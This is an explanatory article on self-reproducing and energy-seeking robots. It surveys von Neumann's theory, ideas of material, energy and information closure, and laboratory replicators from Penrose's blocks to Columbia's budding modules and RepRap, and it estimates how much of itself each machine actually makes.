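# Self-reproducing and energy-seeking robots: what existing machines do and what they imply for machine ecosystems

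## What counts as a self-reproducing machine, a survival program and a machine ecosystem?

A self-reproducing, or self-replicating, machine makes another working machine of its own kind. Since the early 2000s, engineers have built a few robots that do this in the laboratory, using parts that people laid out for them. Energy-seeking robots, such as vacuum cleaners that drive back to their docks when their batteries run low, are far more common. Engineers have mostly developed the two kinds of robot separately. A machine that could both find its own power and build its own successors would matter much more, because it would need no owner to maintain its population and might come to use the same energy and metals that people use.

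How close we are to self-reproducing machines depends heavily on what counts as reproduction. A photocopier makes copies, a computer virus spreads, and a robot arm on an assembly line may build other robot arms. The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to say with any precision what else a machine must do to count as self-reproducing.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann worked on the problem in lectures of 1948 and 1949, which his editor Arthur Burks later completed and published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He began by observing that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that complexity decreases from maker to product. Yet he also observed that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over long periods, more complicated. He wanted to show that a machine could, in theory, do the same.

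His imaginary machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of loose parts. The 1948 version used eight kinds of part: four that process signals, a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a device that welds parts together and another that cuts them apart. He proposed to build three units from such parts. The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine X, coded as a chain of girders like a punched tape, and builds X from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, turns any description into two copies. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off. With φ(X) standing for the description of X, the machine runs as follows.

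1. C starts B, which consumes φ(X) and leaves two copies of it.
2. C starts A, which consumes one copy and builds X.
3. C ties the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

So far the machine has only built a different machine, X, and attached a description of X to it. But X can be any machine, so let X be A + B + C. The machine A + B + C, carrying φ(A + B + C), then produces a second A + B + C with its own φ(A + B + C) attached, which can repeat the process. Burks pointed out in an editorial note that the parent has used up its description and cannot reproduce again. If B makes three copies of the description instead of two, parent and offspring each end up with one.

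Von Neumann defined A and B completely, and C in terms that hold for any X, before he chose X. He argued that this order avoids the apparent circularity of a machine that needs a description of itself before it exists.

The scheme works because the machine uses the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as text to copy. Following the description builds the offspring, and copying it gives the offspring a description of its own, without which it could not reproduce. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, and Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) note in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that von Neumann drew this distinction before the structure of DNA was discovered. He also considered a machine that would inspect an existing object and copy it directly, but the parts of a body connect in every direction, which makes it hard to keep track of which ones have already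 been listed. A description is easier to copy because it is a chain with a beginning and an end.

A separate description also gives the machine heredity. If the machine has a further unit D, which can be any device, and the description includes it, the offspring will have D too. A random change in the part of the description that covers D produces offspring with a modified D, which they pass on. A change in the part that covers A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. Von Neumann suggested requiring that a self-reproducer be able to pass on mutations, which would exclude a growing crystal, since it makes more crystal but nobody wants to call that self-reproduction. Robot builders have mostly worked to a looser standard and aimed at exact copies.

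He took the parts as given, though he warned that choosing parts that are too large would make the problem trivial. He also left fuel and energy out of his first design, thinking he might later add a battery as another kind of part. These two omissions trouble robot builders most. *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of the subject (2020), lists what a physical version would have to add: ways to collect and store materials and energy, probably self-repair, and a way to clear away dead parts before they clog the environment.

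### What the machine starts from

The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the term *Rahmen* (frame) for everything a self-reproducing system needs from outside: raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts and tools. According to Taylor and Dorin's chapter *More Recent Developments*, Zuse held that a system's degree of autonomy depends on how complex a frame it requires.

For robots, the most informative part of the framework is the material they start from, because it determines how much of the work the machine does itself and how much has already been done in a factory. The easiest starting materials are finished modules, standard units that usually have their own motor and battery, which the robot only has to find and join in the right order. Simple parts such as girders, gears, motors and circuit boards need much more positioning and fastening. The hardest is raw material,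 because the machine must make the parts before it can assemble anything.

A photocopier is not on this scale, because it copies pages and not photocopiers. The page does not reproduce itself either. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proposes a test that makes the reason fairly precise. The test is to interfere with an object and see what happens to its offspring. A change to the object's code should appear in the next generation. A change to its machinery should not, because the offspring's machinery is built afresh from the code. Removing the machinery should stop the copying. A smudge on a page does reappear in the copies, so the page behaves like code. But the copying machinery is a separate photocopier, and nothing on the page describes how to build one. Doubrovinski devised the test for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change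 state by fixed rules, so applying it to photocopiers is a stretch, though a natural one. The same reasoning rules out each of von Neumann's units on its own. A constructor supplied with its own description builds another constructor, but the new one has no description and so cannot build a third.

A computer virus comes closer, since its own instructions direct the copying. It still relies on a processor and an operating system that it did not make. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes this point about copied files in general. A virus starts with a complete working computer, which is more than even the most generous supply of modules, and adds no hardware, so it reproduces as a program but not as a machine.

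A robot arm that assembles robot arms starts from finished modules if it bolts together a few prebuilt joints, or from simple parts if it receives motors, bearings, castings and control boards separately. Von Neumann's warning applies here, because a careless definition would count an arm as self-reproducing even if it only pushed the last plug into an otherwise complete arm. On a real assembly line, each arm performs only some of the steps, so it is the line as a whole that reproduces arms. Zuse had something like this in mind with his "self-reproducing workshop".

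The biochemist Hofmeyr describes the cell as a factory that makes parts from raw materials and then assembles them. The robot arm only does the assembly. Even a bacterium, though, needs nutrients from its surroundings. Taylor and Dorin hold that no system is truly self-reproducing, because the process always involves an environment as well as the thing being copied. Machines differ by degree in how much they need from outside.

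### Closure

Closure expresses the same idea as the share of parts, materials, energy and information that a machine, or the factory it belongs to, can supply itself. Freitas and Merkle's survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) distinguishes three requirements. Matter closure means the system can handle material in all the ways its own construction requires. Energy closure means it can generate enough power in the right forms, and information closure means it can control the whole process. Taylor and Dorin divide the material requirement further. A machine has *production closure* if it can make all its components, and *material closure* if it can also gather the raw materials for them from its surroundings. A 3D printer that printed all its own parts from purchased plastic and metal would have production closure but not material closure.

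Someone has to supply the parts that the machine cannot make. Freitas and Merkle mention the nickname "vitamin parts" for these, after vitamin C, which people must eat although most other vertebrates make their own. Microchips are at the top of most lists of such parts, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. A high closure figure can be misleading, because a robot that makes 95 per cent of its own weight but not its processor will produce no working robots if deliveries stop. In a 1980 study of lunar factories, NASA also asked whether the system can make enough of each part and make them fast enough, which a single percentage doesn't show.

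Freitas and Merkle see no fundamental obstacle to full closure, and they cite as evidence the factories of the United States, which together evidently produce more factories. Critics have objected that such an economy includes people and would soon stop without them. Freitas and Merkle reply in their book, in part, that a system that builds all its own structure deserves to be called "self-replicating" whether people or computers control it. I don't think the case for full closure should rest on that argument.

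The American factories show closure of matter and energy, but not the closure of information that machines would need to persist without people. The book's example of closure of information is computer viruses, which copy themselves without guidance, but inside computers that people have built and powered. No artificial system has yet shown all three kinds of closure at once.

### Recharging, survival programs and valuing survival

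Energy autonomy is a robot's ability to get the energy it needs without a person recharging or refuelling it. Like closure, it is a matter of degree. The vacuum cleaner can recharge itself, but only where someone has installed a dock and a power company supplies electricity.

Energy autonomy is different from a will to live, though the two are easily confused. A robot vacuum cleaner recharges because a rule sends it to its dock when its battery falls below a certain charge. That rule may be no more important than the one that steers it around table legs.

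A survival program is the part of a robot's control that keeps it in working order, above all by keeping its stored energy above a minimum. It takes precedence over the robot's task. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) calls such conditions "survivability constraints". In its example, each robot in a team must always have enough energy to reach a charging station with a set minimum left. A robot far from the charger therefore has to turn back with more charge than one close by. The robots can make only those movements for their task that satisfy this constraint.

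Keeping robots charged can interfere with their other tasks. *Resilience and Energy-Awareness in Constraint-Driven-Controlled Multi-Robot Systems* (2022) simulated six robots that had to cover an area and keep formation. The energy constraints pulled them away from both tasks, but every robot stayed above the minimum energy level except one, which broke down away from its charger and could not get back.

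Valuing one's own survival is different from what the simulated robots do, which is keep a number above a limit. That constraint doesn't cover being switched off, dismantled or replaced by a better model. Many agents could also have reason to protect themselves without valuing survival for its own sake. Survival is then an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, as a delivery robot recharges in order to deliver. In the interview *Robots eating other robots*, Philippe Wyder, who builds robots that absorb parts from other robots, gives an example in which survival is instrumental even though it has the highest priority. He argues that machines sent to build a lunar colony should have survival as their first objective, because a platform that does not survive will not build the colony.

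If a robot keeps charging itself after its task is over, that is poor evidence about its values. An agent with only instrumental reasons to survive would have no reason left to continue, but a plain survival program would keep running simply because nobody wrote a condition to end it. Taylor and Dorin describe how machines might acquire survival as a goal without any designer putting it there. If machines reproduced with variation, natural selection would preserve those whose makeup and behaviour best served survival and reproduction. This would require a reproducing population to begin with.

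### Machine ecosystems

A machine ecosystem is a population of machines that draw on shared energy and materials and affect one another's persistence. Ten robots sharing two chargers nearly meet this definition, because the longer one robot charges, the less charging time is left for the others. But people replace those robots when they wear out. A self-sustaining machine ecosystem would have to replace its own losses, which requires closure as well as power.

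Taylor and Dorin warn that, in an extreme case, evolving physical replicators could form a parallel ecosystem and deprive the existing one of matter, energy and space. In the same chapter, they call a complex physical replicator with full material closure "a distant dream".

Engineers also use the term "robot ecology", in two largely unrelated senses. Magnus Egerstedt, a control engineer, uses it to mean designing a robot around its environment. *Robot ecology* (Egerstedt and colleagues, 2018) applies the ecological idea of a tight coupling between an organism and its habitat to robots whose tasks outlast a single battery charge. Notomista and Egerstedt (2018), in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, cite ecological studies which found that the constraints of an environment strongly determine how animals behave in it. An engineer can therefore write down the constraints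 and let much of the robot's behaviour follow from them. Some of the resulting machines are very slow, and according to the UCI Podcast's *Taking It Easy* they spend long periods doing nothing. A single robot can have an ecology in this sense, even if it never builds or repairs another robot.

Hod Lipson's group at Columbia University, to which Wyder belonged, describes an ecosystem of machines that sustain one another with material. Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* contrasts the usual robot body, a closed system that can neither grow nor repair itself, with robots that take in parts from their surroundings or from other robots. It presents the work as a step towards "self-sustaining robot ecologies". Other machines are essential to this idea, which emphasises parts more than power. A lasting machine ecosystem would need what both groups are working on.

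In *Proteins Perform Cellular Functions*, Dill, Jernigan and Bahar imagine a device that improves in stages, first seeking its own supplies and energy, and later repairing and perhaps replicating itself. Cells do all of this. Some robots have obtained their own energy and others have replicated, but so far none has done both.

| | People supply the energy | The machine obtains its own energy |
|---|---|---|
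| **Does not reproduce** | Robot arm on an assembly line | Robot that returns to its charger; Egerstedt's slow field robots |
| **Reproduces** | Laboratory robots that assemble copies from supplied parts | Empty (among living things, bacteria) |

The empty cell is the one for a machine that both reproduces and obtains its own energy.

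## Which robots have built copies of themselves?

A handful of machines have built copies of themselves, all from ready-made parts. *Evolution of Things* (2011), a paper on how physical robots might evolve, noted that robots could copy a body made of standard modules as long as the supply lasted, but that how they might make the modules remained unsolved "even in principle". The self-copying robots that engineers have built since then still copy only the arrangement of their parts, which are made in factories.

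Because the parts are ready-made, building a copy only requires getting each one to the right place. In the oldest demonstrations, the parts came together by chance. Later, at Cornell University and MIT, people placed the parts at fixed points and a program controlled the assembly. In the newest work, from Columbia University, the parts can lie loose, but a person steers the robot to them.

### Copying by collision

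In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose, working with his son Roger, cut plywood blocks with hooks on them and stood them in a narrow channel. When he shook the channel, loose blocks only bumped into one another. If he first added a hooked pair, the same shaking made other blocks hook together into pairs. The blocks could hook in two ways, and each new pair hooked the same way as the first. Penrose also designed blocks to copy a longer string of colours, though Saul Griffith's MIT thesis *Growing Machines* (2004) notes that this version did not run by itself.

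The chemist Homer Jacobson did something similar with a model railway, which he described in *On Models of Reproduction* (1958). Two kinds of self-propelled car, heads and tails, ran around a loop of track with sidings. A head and a tail together on one siding could switch a passing head, and then a passing tail, onto the next siding, where they made a second pair. This could continue until the cars or sidings ran out. A pair of cars or blocks could only bring about another pair, and most of the ingenuity was in the design of the track and the hooks.

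Griffith wanted to copy a longer string without anyone touching it. He built nearly 60 square plastic tiles, each 5 centimetres across and about 26 grams, with a battery, a small processor and two latches. The tiles floated on an air table while jets of air from the sides blew them into one another at random. Software made each tile either green or yellow. When two tiles met, they latched and exchanged messages through small coils in their edges. A tile unlatched if its neighbour was the wrong colour (Live Science, *New 'Biological' Robots Build Themselves*).

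Griffith started a run by placing a string of five joined tiles, in the order green, green, yellow, yellow, green, among loose tiles. Loose tiles of the right colours attached to the string, joined to one another and separated from it as a second string in the same order. He let the run continue until there were three copies. Strings of three and four tiles also copied themselves.

In a control experiment with the batteries disconnected, every tile stayed latched to whatever it hit. The tiles clumped together faster than in any of the programmed runs, but the clumps had holes and came out differently each time. The programs therefore determined which tiles stayed together after the air jets pushed them into each other.

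Each copy can serve as a pattern for further copies, so the number of strings should grow faster and faster. *Machines making other machines* (Levine, 2005) described correct strings as duplicating exponentially. The rules would allow that, but Griffith's table was too small to show it. With about 40 tiles, copying of the three-tile strings seemed to speed up around the fourth copy, but it had slowed by the sixth, when at least half the tiles were in strings or partial strings. Collisions also snapped wires in the tiles, and a tile that lost power could not release its neighbours because its latches were closed by default.

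Griffith believed this was the first autonomous self-replicating machine, which seems slightly at odds with his own account of Penrose's pairs, since they also copied themselves when shaken. Unlike most later robots, his strings carry information. A string with a different order of colours would produce copies with that order, so a change would pass to the next generation, as von Neumann thought it should. A string of tiles is hardly a robot, though, because it cannot move or pick anything up and depends on the air to bring it parts.

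### Parts in known places

The first well-known robot to pick up its own parts came from Hod Lipson's laboratory, then at Cornell. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005, in *Nature*) describes a robot made of identical cubes. Each cube is about 10 centimetres on a side and is split along a diagonal plane into two halves that swivel against each other. Electromagnets on the faces let the cubes attach and detach. A tower of cubes can bend over, grip another cube and put it down somewhere else.

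Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes how a tower of four cubes copies itself. The tower bends over and sets its top cube on the table. The remaining three cubes fetch new ones from "feeding stations" and stack them on the first. The unfinished copy has to help because a tower cannot reach over another of the same height. In the last step, the copy stands itself up.

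The whole process takes about two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. The figure caption in *Nature*, which the blogger pmokeefe (2005) quotes in *Robotics*, gives the same time and adds that people intervened only to replenish the cubes at the two feeding points.

Nobody steered this robot, which made it more autonomous than the Columbia robots that followed two decades later. It could work without an operator because its surroundings were so orderly. Every cube held a processor with the step-by-step instructions, and sensors detected when a new cube had attached. The robot reached for places where people were supposed to have put cubes, and did not search for them. It drew electricity through contacts in the table. Keeping the cubes from toppling while they moved was a problem even at this size, and Lipson told Live Science that taller robots would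 run into practical difficulties.

Since all the cubes carry the same program, the copy should be able to make a copy of its own. It is less clear whether copying could continue for several generations, which *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), a report on the group's follow-up work, still presented as the ideal. By then the cubes weighed 625 grams each, and an evolutionary search on a computer had found three flat designs that could make complete replicas. The group had also replaced a yes-or-no definition of self-replication with a measure that gives a lower value to a machine that makes imperfect replicas, needs very particular surroundings or outside help, or is very simple to begin with. A tower of four cubes on a powered table does well on the accuracy of its replicas but badly on the other criteria.

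Copying is a greater achievement when the robot starts from simpler parts. Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University tried this, and Lee and Chirikjian's *Robotic Self-Replication* (2007) reported a physical demonstration from what its subtitle calls "low-complexity parts". The robot still needed orderly surroundings. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and the Cornell cubes as examples of research that stayed largely within simulation or within structured, partly scaffolded environments.

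Neil Gershenfeld's group at MIT wants robots that can first build more robots to share the work on large structures. Its robots crawl like inchworms over a lattice of small building blocks, called voxels, and add new blocks as they go. In the group's 2022 paper, *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, by Amira Abdel-Rahman and colleagues, the swarms replicated only in simulation. Gershenfeld said in MIT News' *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures* that the real robots could walk and place parts, but that the group was almost, but not quite, at the point where one robot makes another "and it walks away". The magnetic joints between the modules were too weak for this.

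Two years later, the group had a robot that could assemble a physical copy of itself. In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld (2024) replaced the magnetic joint with a stronger solder joint that the modules can melt and reset themselves. The robot has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. A person hands it the modules for the second robot one at a time at a fixed spot, and it stacks them. The first module must contain the new robot's main controller. Once that module is in place and connected to power, the new robot heats its own joints as each remaining module arrives. When the stack grows too tall for the builder to reach the top, the half-built robot bends down to receive the last modules, much as the Cornell tower did.

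The stronger joint makes assembly slow but produces a more useful robot. Each connection takes about six minutes to melt and cool, so soldering the seven joints of one robot takes some 40 minutes. The two robots went on to build a small beam together, passing blocks from one to the other, and the beam held the weight of one of them. A central computer planned the movements in advance, and the robots carried them out with little feedback. When Smith and colleagues walked a robot back and forth along a beam, it failed 7.1 per cent of the time, mostly because it could not detect when a step had gone wrong.

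They showed one robot building another. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) introduces MILAbot, a newer MIT design that also uses self-soldering modules. Its designers say they built it with "eventual self-assembly in mind", so copying is still a plan.

### Growth with a person at the keyboard

Lipson's group, now at Columbia, has since dropped both the cubes and the feeding stations. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) use a bar-shaped module called the Truss Link. It weighs 280 grams and is 28 centimetres long when contracted. Two motors can push out its ends to extend it to 43 centimetres. Each end holds a magnetic ball that turns freely, so two ends will attract each other from a wide range of angles, and several can meet at one point. A link detaches by pulling the magnet back inside its shell. Every link has its own batteries, processor and Wi-Fi,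 and the materials cost more than $200. On its own, a link can only crawl forwards and backwards.

Wyder and colleagues use "robot metabolism" to mean growth under two restrictions. The robot may get no outside help in growing except from other robots made of the same components. It may also take in only energy and material, and the material must be robots or robot parts. Truss Link robots meet these conditions by adding links that each carry their own charged batteries.

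The main experiment used seven links on a carpeted course 3.9 metres long, and it went as follows.

1. Three of the links joined into a triangle and another three into a three-pointed star.
2. The triangle connected to the star, which gave a flat shape like a diamond with a tail.
3. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded up until its tail met its tip. The six links now formed the six edges of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base.
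4. The tetrahedron toppled its way to the seventh link, picked it up and used it as a walking stick.

Every step made the robot more capable. A triangle can steer around an obstacle that would stop a single link, and a tetrahedron can topple onto things that a flat shape cannot climb. Adding the seventh link let the tetrahedron move down a 10-degree slope more than 66.5 per cent faster.

The robot with the walking stick is faster because it takes a step in 16 seconds instead of 36, although each step covers less ground, about 0.20 body lengths against 0.27 without the stick. Its speed rose from about 1.8 to 3.0 millimetres a second. It also tended to turn away from the slope, so its speed varied a great deal, and the team excluded any stretch where a robot got stuck or crawled off the course. The measured gain therefore applies only to successful downhill walking.

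In all the physical experiments, a person controlled the links, using a keyboard to move them individually or start ready-made movement scripts. Folding up the tetrahedron was the hardest part. Over 37 attempts, the researchers adjusted the course, for example by moving the obstacle and flattening the carpet, while the operator learned to handle a tail that swung like an upside-down pendulum. After the final adjustment, the links first formed a tetrahedron on the sixth try.

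Because a skilled operator can make a difficult assembly look easy, the team also simulated the links without an operator. In 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, the links started at random positions in the same part of the course and received random commands. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3 per cent of the runs, and no tetrahedron formed in any of them. A triangle and a star were present at the same time in only 9.2 per cent, so most of the diamonds must have formed by a different route from the one in the experiment.

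Wyder and colleagues argue that more runs, or longer ones, would have produced some tetrahedra, and that the links could therefore "grow" even if they acted at random. This inference is weak because the operator's success shows that a tetrahedron is physically possible, but not how often random commands would produce one. Zero in 2,000 runs is compatible with a chance of up to about 1 in 670 per run, but equally with a chance too small to ever observe.

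The robots could also replace a part. When its battery runs low, a Truss Link is programmed to contract fully and release its magnets, which the paper compares to the programmed death of cells. In the test, a seven-link robot latched onto a spare link. The link it used as a walking stick then went through the shutdown sequence, let go and rolled down the slope. The robot toppled twice to get into position, then lifted the spare and swung it inside its frame. It was walking again a little over six minutes after the start. Recovering from a fall was less reliable. Three different shapes reassembled themselves after dropping off a ledge, but several other attempts failed, and in some of those, links were flung down the ramp.

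In a final experiment, one robot helped make another. A seven-link robot stood on a raised platform with a slot. Below it, a triangle and a star crawled into place and joined at one corner. The robot above lowered its walking stick through the slot, caught that corner and lifted it while the star's free ends shuffled to the other corners of the triangle. It then dropped the finished tetrahedron, which crawled away. The team needed 61 trials to work out the method, and after the last change to the set-up it built three tetrahedra in ten attempts. Most of the failures came from operator mistakes, low batteries or lost Wi-Fi.

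This is close to reproduction but is not yet reproduction. The main experiment showed growth, since seven links became one robot, with no parent and no second robot. In the crane experiment, one robot helped another form, but the helper had seven links and the new robot had only six. The new robot lacked the part that the helper had used to lift it. The helper also assisted with only one step, and the triangle and the star came together without it.

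The missing part of the cycle is fairly small. The robots would be reproducing if the new tetrahedron picked up a seventh link, climbed onto the platform and lifted the next one. In the main experiment a tetrahedron picked up a seventh link, and in the other a seven-link robot did the lifting. Wyder and colleagues did not run the steps as a cycle, and one step succeeded three times in ten, so a long chain of descendants would be unlikely.

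### A parent that buds

In October 2026 Lipson's group reported a robot whose reproduction does leave both a parent and an offspring of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues again started from a single type of module, this time two flat triangular segments connected by two motorised joints. Magnets in both ends let any end dock with any other. Each module has its own battery and processor and can fold from flat into a three-dimensional shape. The group used these modules to build a three-module "trilobite" and a five-module "seal" with a pair of rear flippers.

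The seal starts with five spare modules scattered around it. An operator watches and sends it one command at a time from a web browser, to step forward, turn left or turn right. The seal collects the spares one by one until it is dragging five flat modules behind its own five. The spares fold into a second seal, still attached to the first. A pre-programmed sequence then makes the two bodies pull against each other, so that the magnetic joint between them opens while the joints inside each body hold. The trilobite does the same with three spares.

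Zhang and colleagues write the process as

R(O) + E → R(O ∪ E) → R(O) + R(E)

where O is the set of modules in the original robot, E is the set of spares, and R means a connected robot made from a set. The parent collects the spares, the two sets form one large body, and the body separates.

They also state the conditions the two robots must meet at the end. Each robot can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every module and a line for every connection. The graphs of the parent, the offspring and the intended design must all have the same pattern of connections, and both robots must have the same number of modules, three for a trilobite and five for a seal. The Columbia tetrahedra from the crane experiment would fail because one robot has seven links and the other has six.

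The condition is necessary but, as the paper points out, not sufficient. A graph does not record whether the motors work or how the joints are bent, so five modules lying flat have the same graph as a finished seal. The group therefore also drove the new seal through several turns after it separated.

A second measure, σ, is the number of original modules still in the parent plus the number of new modules in the offspring, divided by the total number of modules. Both seal and trilobite score 1, because the parent keeps its whole body and the offspring is built entirely from new modules, as when a yeast cell or a hydra buds. If a robot split down the middle and each half replaced its missing modules with new ones, σ would be 0.5. The Cornell tower gives its top cube to its copy, so it would score 0.75 if it kept the other three.

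The evidence is still thin. Zhang and colleagues report one successful demonstration for each body, give no success rate, and describe the results as preliminary. No sensor confirmed whether a module had docked, so the operator judged this by eye. The offspring has the same hardware as its parent, so it could in principle collect modules too, but nobody has tested whether it can produce a third generation.

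Compared with the Cornell tower of 2005, the seal carries its own power and can use parts scattered on the floor. Unlike the tower, it needs a person to find the parts and aim it at them. This may be the easiest gap to close, because the operator uses only three commands and ordinary eyesight, and the group says it is working on sensor-guided control. Producing repeated generations could be harder, because an error that hardly matters in one copy, such as a slightly misaligned magnet, may spoil the next.

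### Clusters of frog cells

Xenobots are small clusters of living frog cells that researchers shape by hand, often to a computer's design. Kriegman, Blackiston, Levin and Bongard reported in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021) that such clusters could make more of their kind. The researchers put several clusters in a dish with thousands of loose frog cells. As the clusters swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles. The cells in a pile stuck together, and the larger piles grew the tiny beating hairs that xenobots swim with. These new clusters could make piles too when placed among fresh loose cells.

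Ball-shaped clusters reproduced for at most two generations before the process died out. The researchers then used a computer to search for a better shape in simulation and found an open C, which gathers cells more effectively. Parents of that shape raised the maximum to four generations, more than any of the Cornell, MIT or Columbia groups has reported.

Sources disagree on whether this is reproduction by robots. In *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, the announcement from the universities involved, Brown calls them the first "self-replicating living robots". There is some case for this description, since people design and build the first generation, and the parents assemble the offspring by moving material around, as von Neumann's imaginary constructor did. Zhang and colleagues, however, cite the same experiment as work on biological organisms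 and contrast it with the much harder task of getting electromechanical systems to reproduce.

The second description fits better. The loose cells arrive alive, with their own store of energy and the ability to stick together and grow hairs, so a xenobot parent does little more than push them together. Its design isn't inherited either, because a pile of cells rounds up into a ball whatever the shape of the cluster that swept it together. Doubrovinski's test is whether a change to an object's code reappears in its offspring, and the C shape, the only thing the computer designed, does not. The experiment shows that very simple movements can be enough for reproduction when the parts are capable enough, but capable parts are expensive for a robot made of motors and circuit boards.

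| Machine | What people supplied | What guided the assembly | What it produced | What failed or remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks, 1950s | Hooked plywood blocks, a first pair, shaking | Chance, in a narrow channel | Several further pairs | Longer strings did not copy by themselves |
| Jacobson's trains, 1958 | Powered cars, track, a first pair | Switches on the track | Further pairs | Ends when cars or sidings run out |
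| Griffith's tiles, 2004–05 | About 40 powered tiles, a first string, air jets | Chance collisions and the tiles' programs | Three copies of a five-tile string | Tiles ran out before growth could become exponential |
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | Cubes at two feeding stations, power from the table | Stored program, no operator | One four-cube copy in about 2.5 minutes | Several generations still an aim in 2007 |
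| Lee and Chirikjian's robot, 2007 | Low-complexity parts | Structured surroundings | A physical demonstration | Depends on the prepared surroundings |
| MIT assembler, 2022 | Voxel modules | Planning software | Copies in simulation only | Joints too weak for a physical copy |
| MIT assembler, 2024 | Eight modules, handed over one by one | Movements planned on a central computer | One working copy, which helped to build a beam | 7.1 per cent failure rate in walking tests |
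| Robot Metabolism | Charged Truss Links, a purpose-built course | Operator at a keyboard | One growing robot; three assisted tetrahedra in the last ten attempts | Full reproductive cycle not attempted |
| Robotic Budding, 2026 | Three or five charged modules, scattered | Operator, then a programmed separation | One offspring for each of two bodies | Third generation and success rate unknown |
| Xenobots, 2021 | Living frog cells, fresh for each generation | Undirected swimming | Up to four generations | Offspring do not inherit the designed shape |

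## How much of a robot can robots make?

The robots that have copied themselves assembled the copies from finished modules and made none of the parts. Some machines do make parts. A desktop 3D printer called RepRap prints the plastic pieces for more RepRaps, and automated lines in a Californian factory wind the motors for the humanoid robots that the factory sells. In 1980 a NASA study team designed, but did not build, a factory for the Moon that would make everything, including copies of itself.

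How close any of these machines comes to closure depends on the measure used. The share of itself that a machine makes can be measured by number of parts, weight, cost, or the information needed to build it. For a single machine, that share can be several times larger by one measure than by another, as it is for RepRap.

### RepRap's several percentages

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, invented RepRap in the mid-2000s. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes how the machine works. A motor pushes a plastic filament into a heated chamber and out through a half-millimetre nozzle to build an object in layers. The frame is made of threaded steel rods joined by printed plastic parts. Bowyer's team ruled out any printing process that needed a laser or an inkjet head, because a RepRap was unlikely to be able to make one. Apart from the motors and electronics,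 nearly all the parts it cannot print are sold in ordinary hardware shops.

In 2007, a commercial 3D printer made the plastic parts for the first RepRap. The RepRap then printed all the plastic parts for a second machine except a belt tensioner. People assembled the second machine, which worked as well as the first. On 29 May 2008, it printed its own missing tensioner in about 20 minutes.

Jones and colleagues report that RepRap makes 48 per cent of its own parts by count, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. Including these fasteners lowers the figure to 13 per cent, because they make up 73 per cent of the machine's parts. Gluing the frame together would raise the figure but make the machine harder to repair. Some users replaced the rolling bearings with plain ones, which raised the share excluding fasteners to 57 per cent. RepRap's website has given a figure of 70 per cent.

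The shares by weight are lower. The paper gives the total weight of two versions and the volume of their printed parts, and the plastic they use weighs about 1.25 grams per millilitre when solid. The printed parts therefore weigh at most 1.5 of the 14 kilograms of the first version, Darwin, and at most 1.4 of the 7 kilograms of the second, Mendel. The share by count is 48 per cent for both, but Mendel makes nearly twice as large a share of its own weight as Darwin because the rest of the machine became lighter while the amount of plastic hardly changed.

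| Way of measuring | Share RepRap makes |
|---|---|
| Parts, without fasteners | 48% |
| Parts, without fasteners, using plain bearings | 57% |
| Parts, with fasteners | 13% |
| Weight, first version | at most about 11% |
| Weight, second version | at most about 20% |

The printed parts' share of the cost is harder to measure because it depends on how those parts are priced. The materials for a Mendel cost about €350 at retail prices, and the plastic accounts for little of that. But someone without access to a RepRap would have to pay a printing firm for the finished parts, which would make the printed share much larger. One RepRap owner, who printed parts to sell to other builders, traded the first set for a case of dark ale.

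RepRap supplies little of the information needed to copy it. A separate computer, which the printer does not make, cuts the digital designs into layers and sends the printer its movements, and a person has to know how the pieces fit together. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, a 2022 paper, analyzes self-replication using entropy and information theory and describes a "degree of self-replication" that measures how complex a replicating system is. Printing a thousand identical brackets would count for less on such a measure than assembling one motor.

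Bowyer deliberately left assembly to people. Jones and colleagues write that machines make accurate parts tirelessly but "fumble at manipulative tasks that would not tax a small child". They compare RepRap to clover, which needs bees to reproduce and rewards them with nectar. People assemble new RepRaps because a RepRap also prints things they want. Under this arrangement, the population grew, on a conservative estimate, from four machines at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later. Nobody knows how many of these were built from parts printed by a RepRap, because the total includes printers that were made by other means but can print RepRap parts.

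RepRap could not make its own electronics, and most builders bought them as a kit. The team used sales of these kits to estimate that at least 3,000 machines existed. They could not count machines from the designs or the plastic parts, because the designs were free and anyone could print the parts.

### What the last few per cent weigh

Suppose a one-tonne machine makes 95 per cent of its own mass. Each copy then needs 50 kilograms of supplied parts. To grow from one machine to 1,024, the population must double ten times and build 1,023 new machines, which takes about 51 tonnes of supplies. In general,

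supplied mass = (N − 1) × m × (1 − c)

where N is the final number of machines, m is the mass of each and c is the closure by mass. With closure of 99 per cent, the same population would need about 10 tonnes, and with 70 per cent it would need 307. An improvement from 95 to 99 per cent sounds small but cuts the deliveries by four-fifths. The deliveries also come late. Half of the 51 tonnes goes into the last doubling, so a population could grow for some time on a modest stock and then stop rather suddenly.

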